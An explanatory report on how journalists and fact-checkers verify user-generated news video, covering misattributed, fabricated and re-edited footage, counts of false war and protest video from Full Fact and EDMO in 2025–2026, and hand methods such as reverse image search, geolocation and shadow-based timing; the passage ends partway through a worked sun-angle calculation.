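# Verifying user-generated video in the news: how fabricated and misattributed footage is detected, and why checking by hand does not scale

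## What does it mean to verify a video posted by the public?

Verifying a user-generated video means establishing, before it goes on air or online, where it came from and whether it shows what the person posting it claims. User-generated video is filmed or posted by someone outside the news organisation that wants to use it. Journalists also call it eyewitness or crowd-sourced video, and group it with photographs as user-generated content (UGC). *Amateur Footage*, a study of broadcasters by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, defined UGC as photographs and videos by anyone who is not a professional journalist and has no tie to a news organisation. That includes an aid worker's phone footage of a border crossing, but not a reader's comment under an article.

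Newsrooms depend on footage from the public mostly because they have no journalists at the scene. Reuters (2026), the world's largest news agency, has about 2,600 journalists in some 200 locations and still cannot have a reporter at every event. Its verification team sorts through hundreds of photos and videos from the public each day and might publish a dozen.

Newsrooms sometimes rely on footage from the public because their own reporters cannot enter a country or work freely there. The BBC had no access to Burma during the protests of 2007, and when Iran restricted foreign reporters in 2009, the BBC covered the demonstrations mainly through social media, according to BBC News' *How did you help us change the way we report the news?*. Syria accounted for 40 percent of the user-generated material in the three weeks of output that the Tow Center analysed, and the editor-in-chief for news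 at euronews told the researchers that the channel had no other way to cover the war. Even in countries that reporters can enter freely, a camera crew may not be where an event happens. The US journalism institute Poynter (2026) lists the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal officers in Minneapolis among recent major stories driven by bystander and surveillance video.

### The verifier's questions

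Claire Wardle, in *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of a 2014 manual called the Verification Handbook, tells journalists to start from the position that the content is incorrect. They should then check its provenance, source, date and location. With the caption added, that makes five questions:

1. Is this the original upload?
2. Who filmed it?
3. Where?
4. When?
5. Does it show what the caption says?

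Originals matter because people constantly download videos and repost them from their own accounts, a practice journalists call scraping. A scraped copy may show exactly what happened but still be hard to verify, because it has often lost the original description, the original posting time and the link to a person who could answer questions. The US Senate Intelligence Committee released a playlist of 13 YouTube videos that it had used to study the 2013 chemical attack on East Ghouta in Syria. Several came from a channel that regularly reposts other people's footage, and Félim McMahon, of the verification agency Storyful, had to track down the originals.

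The person who uploads a video may not have filmed it. Wardle advises asking uploaders where they were standing, what they could see and what camera they used, because people who did not film the clip will often admit it when asked directly. But when the Tow Center looked at messages sent to uploaders after breaking news, it found some reporters asking for permission to use a picture without checking whether the uploader had taken it.

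Verifying where a video was filmed does not establish when. A verifier may identify the exact corner of a square where a crowd gathered, but the footage may still show last year's protest. Wardle counts the date among the hardest things to establish. Even when the place and date are correct, the caption can be wrong about the cause. An explosion on the stated street and night may have come from a gas main. Malachy Browne, a co-founder of the visual investigations team at the New York Times, says in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that his team asks first whether an event happened, then exactly what happened, and then who did it.

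Even when an event is real, a picture of it may be fake. The United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but Reuters notes that the images some social media users then shared of him in handcuffs were AI-generated.

Occasionally, every check supports a video. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes one such video, of a mudslide after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan. Reuters journalists spoke to the person who filmed it and got the original file, which contained the coordinates of the filming location. They matched buildings, trees, fencing and hills to Google Street View. A satellite image from the next day showed the mudslide at those coordinates, and the US Geological Survey had confirmed the earthquake.

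### Why "verified" is a matter of degree

Wardle writes that it is relatively rare for all the checks to give clear answers, so the decision to use a clip is an editorial one. More often, a newsroom has only some of the answers. For example, it may be certain of the street but rely on a weather report for the date and be unable to reach the person who filmed the clip.

The news agency Storyful grades the source, date and location of each video separately as confirmed, corroborated or unconfirmed, according to the Tow Center. (*The Verification Process*, from WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, gives the lowest grade as "checking".) The Associated Press verifies the uploader separately from the events in the footage. Both agencies pass details of their checks to the newsrooms that buy from them, and the vast majority of those newsrooms add no checks of their own. Newsrooms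 may therefore show a clip without telling the public about much of the uncertainty recorded in the grades.

Many of the managers and senior editors whom the Tow Center interviewed thought of a clip as simply true or false, and relied on experience to decide which. People who checked clips for a living described the work differently. Mark Little, Storyful's founder, preferred "validation" to "verification", and in Nieman Reports' *Truth in the Age of Social Media* described the job as giving a newsroom enough context to judge material that might never be free of risk. Even with better tools, people still have to make that judgement. Reuters now runs every photo and video through several AI detection tools, but the results are sometimes inconclusive, and its journalists make the final call.

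### Three kinds of false video

Misattributed video is genuine footage presented with a false place, date, subject or cause. For example, an account might post someone else's 2019 clip of a warehouse fire in Porto as footage of last night's missile strike on Odesa.

Fabricated video is footage of something that did not happen as shown, because somebody generated it with AI, altered it or staged it. For example, a user might ask a video generator for a bridge falling into the Danube and post the result as news when no bridge has fallen.

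Re-edited video is genuine footage that somebody has cut, reordered or joined in a way that misrepresents what happened. For example, if a bystander records protesters throwing bottles and then police charging, swapping the two shots makes the police seem to have charged first.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact checked a misattributed video of a fire and a fabricated one within seven weeks of each other. *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covers real footage with a false caption. *Fake video of attack on Saudi Arabian tower shared online* (2026) covers an AI-generated skyscraper fire that people shared as a Houthi attack on the PIF Tower in Riyadh. The two posts would look much the same to someone scrolling past, but they require different work from a verifier, because only the market fire has a true date and place to recover.

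An unaltered clip can still be false as news if it is presented as showing a different event. The best-documented example of this problem involves a photograph. On 27 May 2012, as reports came in of a massacre at Houla in Syria, BBC staff saw a picture on Twitter of shrouded bodies in rows. They traced the person who had first distributed it there, asked about its source and published it with a line saying that the BBC could not independently verify it. The photographer Marco Di Lauro had taken it in Iraq in 2003. Nieman Reports records that the BBC removed it after 90 minutes and that few readers or commentators accepted the disclaimer as a defence. In June 2025, a TikTok video was captioned as a huge Iranian bombardment of Israel. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from the verification network of Europe's public broadcasters, describes how a search with stills from the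 clip found a near-match in CNN footage of the 2003 Iraq War.

Video can be fabricated without AI. In April 2012 the BBC examined an anonymous YouTube video in which men who appeared to be Syrian soldiers buried a man alive. The soldiers' trainers looked odd, but a Syrian colleague said that some Syrian units did wear them, and identified the men's accents as Alawite, which was consistent with their being soldiers. However, the victim's voice stayed clear while sand covered his face, as if he wore a microphone, and the clip stopped only a few seconds after his head disappeared, so a performer could have held his breath. The BBC team warned colleagues against using the video but never proved that it was staged. If it was staged, the file was an ordinary recording of a performance, with no digital alteration to find.

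Some cases partly fit both definitions. A video that circulated during India-Pakistan border fighting in 2020 supposedly showed a military strike, but Reuters says it was a clip from the video game Arma 2. The clip showed no real event, yet a verifier could expose it like a misattributed clip, by finding the original.

Verification also involves clearing genuine footage that has been wrongly called fake. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, reported in 2026 that an account on X had accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken it.

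### The basic tools and their names

Several techniques help establish where footage came from. Reverse image search uses a picture instead of words to find earlier or similar copies. The picture can be a keyframe, a still taken from a video to represent a shot, which makes the video easier to search for and compare. Geolocation means working out where someone filmed by matching visible features to maps, satellite images or other pictures. Chronolocation means working out when they filmed, using shadows, weather, dated events or upload times.

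Other tools help establish how a file was made. A detector is software that scores how likely a video is to be AI-generated or altered, using only the file's content. A watermark is a signal, often invisible, that a generating tool adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it has changed. The main standard for these records is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials.

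Even a perfect detector of fabricated images would have passed the Houla photograph, which was real but misattributed. Reverse image search, even if it worked perfectly, may find no earlier copy of newly generated footage of a skyscraper fire.

### How the work became a specialism

Amateur footage made news long before phones had cameras. Abraham Zapruder filmed the assassination of President Kennedy, and George Holliday filmed the beating of Rodney King. The BBC began handling such footage in an organised way with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, when it received thousands of emails, most of them unsolicited. It assigned three journalists to a three-month pilot called the User-Generated Content Hub.

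As the pilot was ending, suicide bombers attacked London's transport network on 7 July 2005, killing 52 people. The BBC at first reported the police explanation that there had been power surges on the underground. According to BBC News, hub staff used emails and texts from passengers to work out where all four bombs had exploded by 09:58, little more than an hour after the attack began. Three of the explosions were in tunnels, where the only cameras were in passengers' phones. For the first time, the BBC led a bulletin with pictures it had not filmed, and the hub became permanent.

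By 2012 the hub had 20 staff. It still received about 3,000 contributions a day, fewer than before, because people had started posting on Twitter, YouTube and Facebook instead. The hub's journalists increasingly looked for footage there, which made verification harder. They could reply to the sender of an email, but a clip they found on YouTube might have passed through several accounts.

Storyful came out of the same shift. Little was a foreign correspondent at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in 2009, frustrated at not going to Tehran for the election. He realised he could see a great deal through Twitter and YouTube, but he didn't know how to trust most of it. He founded the agency in 2010. The Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami, riots in England and the massacre in Norway followed in 2011, and most of the Tow Center's interviewees named that year as the one when newsrooms generally adopted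 public footage. News Corp bought Storyful in 2013. Tobitt (2026), in *Dow Jones CEO*, reported that Storyful would move into the group's Dow Jones business on 29 June 2026 and that verified eyewitness video would remain among its products.

The Verification Handbook, developed by the European Journalism Centre, set out verification methods that any newsroom or aid agency could follow. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, republished an excerpt as *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*. Many of the websites it recommends are outdated, but its main checks are still in use. The handbook advises checking landmarks, weather and shadows, and contacting the person who filmed the video. Reuters' August 2026 description of its own process includes the same steps and, most notably, adds a scan for AI.

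Much of the later development happened outside newsrooms, in open-source investigation, which establishes facts from publicly available material such as posts, maps and satellite images. Browne, who began at Storyful and joined the New York Times in 2016, credits the investigative groups Bellingcat, Forensic Architecture and SITU Research as early inspiration. Grut (2026), in *Convergent Epistemic Practices in Visual Fact-Checking*, also finds that people outside traditional journalism often devised the methods that news organisations later adopted.

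The BBC launched BBC Verify in May 2023 with about 60 journalists. According to BBC News' *Explaining the 'how'*, its remit includes checking video, but the BBC created the brand to show audiences work they had not previously seen. This was a change in practice, since two earlier studies of BBC and Al Jazeera Arabic output, cited by Wardle, found that staff made the checks but rarely told viewers the results.

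### Who does it now

News agencies check the footage that comes in each day. Reuters has a verification team working around the clock from Beijing, Bangalore, Gdansk, London, Mexico and Singapore, which checks footage and clears the rights to it. Broadcasters such as the BBC have their own verification desks. The techniques have also spread to ordinary reporting. Grut observed in 2024 that VG, Norway's largest daily, was using them on routine local stories.

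Investigative teams work more slowly and aim for a higher standard of proof. After Russian forces left the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, Browne's team spent months gathering evidence that he thinks a war crimes tribunal could use. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have invested heavily in similar teams. Volunteers also contribute, often by geolocating war footage and posting their workings for others to correct.

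Fact-checkers usually start later, with a clip that is already spreading, and they publish what they find even when the clip is false. Full Fact and PolitiFact work this way, as does Faktisk Verifiserbar, a unit that Norwegian news organisations set up jointly. A news agency that rejects a video usually doesn't distribute it, so most of the public record of false video comes from fact-checkers.

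## How much false news video is misattributed, and how much is made with AI?

Fact-checkers rarely count videos separately from pictures and written claims, so no single figure shows how much false news video is misattributed and how much is made with AI. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) lists viral posts about the Iran war, and nine of the ten videos on the list were genuine footage with a false label. A much larger European count covers false claims of every kind. In each month from October 2025 to June 2026, 11 to 20 percent of its fact-checks concerned content made or altered with AI.

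### Full Fact's checks on the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within two weeks, Full Fact had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images about the conflict. Because the first count is of videos and the second is of still images, the ratio of about two to one doesn't show how much of the false video was made with AI.

By 13 March, Full Fact had also published fact-checks on 17 of the most viral posts. The table sorts the posts by medium and kind of falsehood.

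| Medium | Misattributed | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 9 | 1 |
| Still pictures | 1 | 6 |

Misattribution accounts for 59 percent of all 17 together, but the share was higher among the false videos, most of which were real recordings, than among the false pictures, most of which were not real photographs.

The misattributed videos came from many places. Footage of a Russian attack on Kyiv was presented as an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain, and footage of a house fire in the United States as a missile strike on the home of the Israeli prime minister's brother. Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly identified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. The only fabricated video on the list showed an American B-2 bomber flying past a US ship in the Persian Gulf. Full Fact describes it as digitally created but does not attribute it, or any other video on the list, to AI.

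The subjects may explain the split between misattribution and fabrication. Eight of the nine misattributed videos show a fire, an explosion or a strike. One burning building looks much like another, so someone who wants footage of an attack can use an old clip. The fabricated pictures mostly show more specific scenes, such as the Burj Khalifa on fire, Ayatollah Khamenei buried in rubble or American soldiers in Iranian captivity. These events had not happened, so there was no real footage of them to reuse.

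Seventeen posts checked by Full Fact, a British charity, are not enough to establish the worldwide ratio of misattributed to AI-made video. Full Fact chose the posts for their popularity, and the list probably also over-represents falsehoods that a checker can prove. That would favour recycled clips over suspected AI videos with no original to find.

### One clip, three false captions

One of the nine videos had already misled people twice. It shows explosions near a building during a warehouse fire in China in 2015. Full Fact saw it with a false caption in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. People shared it as an attack on Tel Aviv in October 2024, after Iran fired missiles at Israel, and again in March 2026.

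People also reused other old clips with new false captions. Full Fact had already checked footage of football celebrations in Algiers when people linked it to Gaza, and in 2026 people shared it as footage of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. A video said to show US bases in the Gulf under fire was from the start of the Iraq war in 2003, and it too had gone viral with wrong captions before.

The warehouse fire is one recording, but it has been used in at least three false stories, each of which may need its own fact-check. Because of reuse like this, misattribution would have a smaller share if we counted distinct recordings instead of false stories.

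Misattributed footage can also be recent. People presented a video of a fireball as an attack on the US embassy in Saudi Arabia, but it had been online since at least 6 February 2026, about three weeks before the war began.

### EDMO's monthly count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which receives EU funding, coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations that includes the news agencies AFP and dpa. EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that each month it asks 55 organisations in the EU and Norway how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of those concerned content made or altered with AI. Usually between 32 and 38 reply.

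| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The 12 percent that EDMO (2026) reported for October 2025 was a record at the time. The share set another record in December, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). It rose again in January, when one fact-check in five involved AI. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) links the January rise to the crises in Venezuela, Iran and the United States and to farmers' protests in the EU. The share fell to about 17 percent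 in February. In March, the first full month of the Iran war, it matched January's peak, and there were slightly more AI articles, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026).

The share then fell by almost half in two months. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests two possible reasons for the drop in April: there was no new event on the scale of the earlier crises, and OpenAI had discontinued Sora, its app for generating video. The monthly totals don't show how much each contributed. In May the share was 11 percent, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026).

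The AI share rose to 15 percent in June, which EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes to a fashion for AI-generated clips of football fans, many of them sexualised. It fell in August and returned to 15 percent in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). Only 17 of that month's articles were about the Iran war, so AI content was not just a product of that war. September's examples included false videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of an erupting volcano in Indonesia.

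Some changes in the AI share have little to do with AI. EDMO's members published 210 articles on AI content in both October 2025 and June 2026. The share was three percentage points higher in June only because they published fewer articles on everything else. The organisations that reply also change from month to month, and each decides what to check. If editors became more interested in AI fakes, the share could rise without any change in what people were posting.

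EDMO counts articles rather than videos, so if ten organisations each debunk the same AI video, that video adds ten to its total.

The biggest obstacle to using the series for video is that EDMO doesn't count video separately. Its AI category includes still images, video and altered sound. In January it included a picture of the officer who shot Renee Good, with facial features generated by AI, as well as videos that purported to show the killing. In June it included match commentary to which somebody had added racist remarks.

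Many of the other 80 to 89 percent of articles concern claims that involve no false footage, such as the story in May that a Ukrainian minister's wife had bought a superyacht with the help of an EU loan. Counting all of these articles as cases of misattributed video would greatly overstate how common it is.

AI's share is larger in the sample kept by the image-checking site ImageWhisperer, which collects claims that fact-checkers around the world have examined. In March 2026, 313 of the sample's 943 claims (33 percent) involved AI, according to ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026). EDMO's figure for the same month was 20 percent. The two figures cover different geographic areas, and ImageWhisperer counts claims while EDMO counts articles, so both could be right.

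ImageWhisperer also sorts claims by type. In March, when a third of the claims involved AI, the most common type was old media in a new context. In its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 1 January to 22 July, the AI share was almost the same, at 1,229 of 3,876 claims (32 percent), but the most common type was a fabricated text claim. The war seems to have temporarily made old footage the most common type.

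### Has generated footage replaced recycled footage?

Some verifiers think a change came with the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. According to the full title of EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025), AI-generated content was leading the false news for the first time. Across all topics, however, AI must have accounted for no more than 12 percent of fact-checks in Europe that month, because 12 percent was a record in October 2025. AI may still have been unusually prominent in material about the war itself, although the misattributed CNN footage from 2003 also spread that month.

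The war of 2026 gives a better test, because EDMO published both a topic count and an AI count for March. Its members wrote 665 fact-checking articles about the war and 338 about AI content on any subject. Even if all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up only 51 percent of the war articles. The actual share was lower, because some of them dealt with other subjects, including the Hungarian election campaign.

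Fact-check articles involving AI rose from 252 in December 2025 to 338 in March 2026, while the number of other fact-checks hardly changed, from 1,353 to 1,352. This is consistent with AI-generated falsehoods adding to older kinds rather than replacing them. The evidence is rough, because the other fact-checks include written claims and four fewer organisations replied in March.

Chopra (2026), writing for AFP on 4 March, also described a mixture of recycled images, video game footage passed off as missile strikes, and AI-generated combat scenes. AFP's fact-checkers had caught pro-Iranian accounts using old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles. A count of AI-generated video leaves out the game footage and all ordinary misattribution.

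Three weeks later, EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) described AI as playing a major role but noted that a lot of real footage was also circulating with misleading captions. It said military censorship had kept independent journalists out of the war zones, leaving a shortage of real pictures. Such a shortage helps both kinds of false video spread, because people want to see the war, and footage of an old explosion or an AI-generated one can stand in for the missing pictures.

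The same mixture appears in false posts about protests. In January 2026 people shared AI-generated footage of protesters in Iran, along with videos of incidents in Greece from the previous November that they presented as Iran. Nine months later, during protests in France, AI-generated posts circulated beside material that reportedly came from French protests in earlier years (Kliszcz, *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation*, 2026). EDMO's report for October also focused on the French protests (EDMO, *Monthly Report no. 5 is out*, 2026).

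### Which kind reaches more people?

A count of fact-checks gives a video with 500 views the same weight as one with 50 million. Suppose that nine old clips have 100,000 views each and one AI video has 50 million. AI then accounts for one video in ten but 98 percent of the views. An old clip could just as easily be the one with 50 million views. To know which kind of false video people mostly see, a researcher would need view counts for each video, sorted by kind.

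Full Fact reports that the miscaptioned videos and AI images it identified in March had thousands of interactions in total, but it does not give separate figures for the two groups.

EDMO lists the most widely circulated false stories each month. Three of the four in January consisted of videos and images that EDMO labelled "AI or out of context": Venezuelans celebrating the capture of Maduro, protests against US immigration agents, and protests in Iran. In March, two of the four mixed AI-generated and otherwise misleading content about the war. In September, one of the five was AI-generated content about the floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another mixed AI and misleading content that supposedly showed Ukrainians being taken to the front by force.

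AI appears in these lists more often than its 15 to 20 percent share of articles in those months would suggest, so AI content may spread more widely than the average false claim. But each "story" gathers many posts, and a single popular AI video could be enough for the story to be labeled as AI, even if most of the posts used old footage. The lists are also based on fact-checkers' reports of what circulated, and EDMO doesn't publish view counts with them.

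Platforms pay popular accounts, which gives some reason to expect large audiences for generated video. EDMO says many people post AI-generated war scenes to earn this income, whichever side they support. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita traced a network of TikTok accounts that did this with AI videos of protests in Iran and Venezuela and in support of Palestine. Somebody making videos for money can keep producing new versions until one becomes popular. Reposting an old clip is also easy, though, and EDMO thinks money is probably a motive there too.

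On 3 March 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform would suspend users from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. Experts doubted that this would solve the problem, according to EDMO. The rule as Bier described it also does not cover misattributed footage, such as video of the 2015 warehouse fire posted as an attack on Tel Aviv.

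## How does an investigator check a video by hand?

An investigator saves the post, searches for earlier copies, traces the person who uploaded the video, and works out where and when it was filmed. Finally, the investigator compares the footage with other evidence and records how certain the result is. The quick steps come first because they can make the slow ones unnecessary. If a video is captioned as last night's explosion but a search finds the same footage in a post from 2015, the caption is false, and the investigator can reject it without finding the street where the video was filmed.

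### Saving the post

The investigator first saves a copy, because the uploader may delete the video or the platform may remove it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for investigations that may lead to court cases. It warns that platforms are especially likely to remove graphic footage, even though it can be strong evidence of a crime. It therefore advises saving the best available version immediately, then looking for a better one.

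A newsroom might keep the video file, the web address, a dated screenshot of the page and the comments, where a viewer may have named the street or recognised the clip from an earlier war. A saved post shows that an account had published this file with this caption by a certain time, which helps if the uploader later changes the caption. It doesn't show that the caption is true.

### Searching for earlier copies

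Next, the investigator extracts keyframes and runs a reverse image search on each one. In a guide that GIJN republished, Aric Toler of Bellingcat recommends using frames from the beginning of the clip or from its key moments. He considers recycled videos relatively easy to catch because the people who post them usually pick footage that was easy to find.

A copy posted before the supposed event disproves the caption, but a search that finds no earlier copy proves much less. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an air strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), the journalist Nilo Tabrizy describes how she checked a video of the aftermath. She searched for several screenshots from it on Google, Bing and Yandex and found that the video had first appeared that same day.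 It was therefore unlikely to be old footage, but it could still have been newly generated.

Searches also miss copies that exist. Toler describes a video of a 2012 Russian military exercise that was presented as a battle near Svitlodarsk in eastern Ukraine in December 2016 and viewed more than 45,000 times. Almost all the search results dated from around the time of the upload, which made the video look genuine, but a soldier laughing during the supposed battle gave it away. Toler suggests imagining what a hoaxer would have searched for. In this case, the Russian words for "training exercises" and "night" brought up the original as the first result.

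Some people mirror a clip, zoom in, add logos or turn it black and white so that image searches won't match it. Hoaxers did several of these things to footage of the 2011 bombing at Moscow's Domodedovo airport and passed it off as the later attacks on the airports in Brussels and Istanbul. Backwards lettering exposes a mirrored clip, but zooming leaves no such clue.

People and chatbots can also mistake new footage for old. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that when news organisations published a picture of the destruction in Minab, the chatbot Grok kept describing it as an old image for hours. Some people also posted that video of the Minab attack came from a 2014 school massacre in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW, the German international broadcaster, compared the two and found that the Peshawar footage looked entirely different. An investigator should therefore open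 any supposed original and compare it with the new clip, whoever or whatever suggested it.

### Finding the first upload and the uploader

If the search finds several copies, the investigator sorts them by date. The Berkeley Protocol recommends calling the oldest one the "first copy found online", because somebody may have deleted an earlier post or shared the video in a private messaging group before it became public.

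Upload dates can make a genuine video appear to predate the event it shows. Wardle warned in 2014 that YouTube stamped videos in Pacific time. If someone in Kyiv filmed an attack at dawn on 3 February and uploaded the video at 08:00, YouTube would have dated it 2 February.

The first upload sometimes shows that a video is genuine. Toler used the YouTube thumbnails of an unsourced clip of a military convoy in Lithuania to find a title, then used the title to find six uploads. The person who posted the oldest one had written about NATO for the US Army's website and was probably a communications official, which made the date and place believable.

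The "golden rule" at the BBC's user-generated content hub was to get the person who posted the material on the phone, according to Nieman Reports. Genuine witnesses are usually eager to talk, so reluctance is a warning sign unless the person is an activist living under a dictatorship. An investigator can check the person's answers against a map or their other posts. Someone who says they filmed in Caracas, for example, will probably have posted about Caracas before. But a conversation proves little if the person did not film the video, as the BBC learned from the Houla photograph.

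### Reading the metadata

A video file can contain metadata such as the time of recording, the type of device and sometimes the coordinates. Most of this is gone by the time a clip reaches an investigator. Platforms usually convert videos on upload so that they play smoothly, and the Berkeley Protocol notes that any remaining metadata then describe the converted file. Missing metadata are therefore no reason for suspicion.

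Metadata are most useful when the uploader sends the original file, as the person who filmed the Ishikawa mudslide did for Reuters. Even then, the camera's clock may have been wrong, or somebody may have edited the data, so the investigator checks the time and coordinates against the picture. Some files also contain a watermark or a provenance record, which need different checks.

### Geolocating a fire

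In March 2026 a video on Instagram supposedly showed an American airbase in Saudi Arabia "burnt to ashes" by an Iranian missile. It had more than 180,000 views when Full Fact checked it. The video showed an enormous fire on the horizon, but the useful clues were a road and some buildings in the foreground.

The match went as follows:

1. Full Fact found an almost identical video, from a similar angle, that a Yemen-based news channel had posted on YouTube in July 2024. Its Arabic title said that it showed Israeli air strikes on the port of Hudaydah.
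2. This gave the checkers one place to examine. They compared the Instagram video with satellite images of the port and found a road that matched.
3. Three details agreed: a roof with "unicef" written on it, panels on the roof of the building next door, and patches of greenery.
4. News reports from July 2024 said that Israeli strikes on the city's refinery and electricity infrastructure had started a huge fire. Full Fact found no credible reports of recent attacks there.

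The details are much stronger evidence together than separately. The UN children's agency works in many countries, so its name could appear on a roof in many towns. But another town is very unlikely to have the same roof, the same panels beside it and plants in the same places.

The 2024 date depends on the YouTube video and the news reports, because the satellite match does not date the video. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, also rejected the Saudi claim and linked the clip to the strikes on the port in July 2024.

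A good match is also evidence that a video isn't AI-generated, though weaker evidence. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) explains that AI-generated videos of the Iran war usually lacked details of a specific place unless the place was famous. A match to an ordinary street is therefore reassuring. But some video generators can start from a real photograph, so a clip could show a fake explosion on a real street.

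The time needed to geolocate an image depends mostly on what it shows. After police arrested a bombing suspect in Linden, New Jersey, in 2016, photographs of the scene showed part of a business sign, with the digits 8211 and the fragments "-ARS" and "-ODY". A search for local phone numbers containing those digits led to Fernando's Auto Sales & Body Work. A bystander's video also showed a sign for Bower Street, which crosses the road where the business stands. Toler thinks an experienced person could do all of this in about five minutes. Without such clues the work is much slower, and Belshaw quotes Bellingcat in *Where in the world is that shadow?* as saying that researchers often spend hours on a geolocation.

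Investigators can't tell where some footage was filmed because it shows only a bare field or a dark room. Wardle adds that maps and satellite images may be out of date, especially where shelling or a storm has destroyed the landmarks. Some activists help by panning up to a minaret or tower before or after they film an event.

### Locating the school in Minab

The Minab school was harder to investigate because Iran had cut off the internet and outside investigators could not visit. According to the EBU, newsrooms in the Eurovision News Spotlight network worked together to locate it. Carlos Baraibar of the Catalan outlet 3Cat Info wrote that satellite imagery showed the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, identifiable by their signs in Farsi. The journalists then used eyewitness videos to confirm the area. The Guardian's *Minab school bombing* describes a similar comparison of verified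 videos with satellite images.

Tabrizy says a source told her that the school was on Resalat Boulevard, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. She spent about 30 minutes looking along the road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for a building like the one in the video. She used large trees and the building's outline to estimate its position. She then saw on Telegram that somebody had already matched the trees, the kerb pattern and the building to a satellite image, which helped her confirm the exact spot.

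Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. Agreement like this is strong evidence if people work separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it is weaker if they have seen each other's answers. Tabrizy had only a rough position before she saw the Telegram post.

Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a video filmed inside a classroom, with rubble covering the desks. The window frames, green benches and wall decorations matched those elsewhere in the school, so Amnesty could connect the video to a building it had identified from outside.

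The same method disproved a rival claim on X that a failed Iranian rocket was to blame. The post, which included a picture of the supposed launch, had more than 1.4 million views, according to Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school found to be footage*. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which can't be seen in Minab, and an investigator placed it in Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away.

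An investigator can work out exactly where a camera was and still have only a vague idea of what it recorded. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examines a video released by Iran's foreign ministry, in which at least ten missiles hit the area within 50 seconds. Bellingcat located the camera using sightlines. If a water tower appears directly in front of a building, the camera must be on the line that passes through both on the map. Two such lines cross where the camera stood, which in this case was probably an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres from the base.

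The fourth explosion hit the area around the school, but another damaged building stood only about 100 metres away, and Bellingcat could not tell which of the two the missile had struck.

### Working out when somebody filmed it

In January 2024 several large British news organisations published a video as footage of American and British air strikes on Yemen. Full Fact found that it showed an explosion at a petrol station in Sanaa, the capital, in September 2023. Geolocation alone would have confirmed that the video came from Yemen, so the newsrooms also needed to check the date.

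The simplest way to establish when an event happened is to find the last evidence from before it and the first evidence from after it. A satellite image from 10:23 on 28 February shows the Minab school undamaged. Videos posted at 11:49 and 12:00 show thick smoke rising from the direction of the base. The strike therefore probably happened between 10:23 and 11:49, which fits the time of 10:45 given by Iranian officials. Weather records can also rule out a date. If it rained all day in Caracas, a video of dry streets there was filmed on another day.

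Shadows can narrow the time further. Suppose a video shows an upright post with a shadow exactly as long as the post is tall. The Sun's elevation *h*, its angle above the horizon, is given by:

tan *h* = height of object ÷ length of shadow

Here tan *h* is 1, so *h* is 45 degrees. The elevation also depends on the place, the date and the time of day:

sin *h* = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

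The declination is the latitude where the Sun passes directly overhead. It changes with the date, from 0 degrees at the equinoxes to about 23.4 degrees north in late June and 23.4 degrees south in late December. The hour angle is the time from solar noon, when the Sun is highest, expressed in degrees at 15 degrees per hour.

If the post is at 32 degrees north and the date is an equinox, the numbers are:

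0.707 = 0.530 × 0 + 0.848 × 1 × cos(hour angle)

The cosine of the hour angle is therefore 0.834, so the hour angle is about 33.5 degrees. Dividing by 15 degrees per hour gives a time 2 hours 14 minutes from solar noon.

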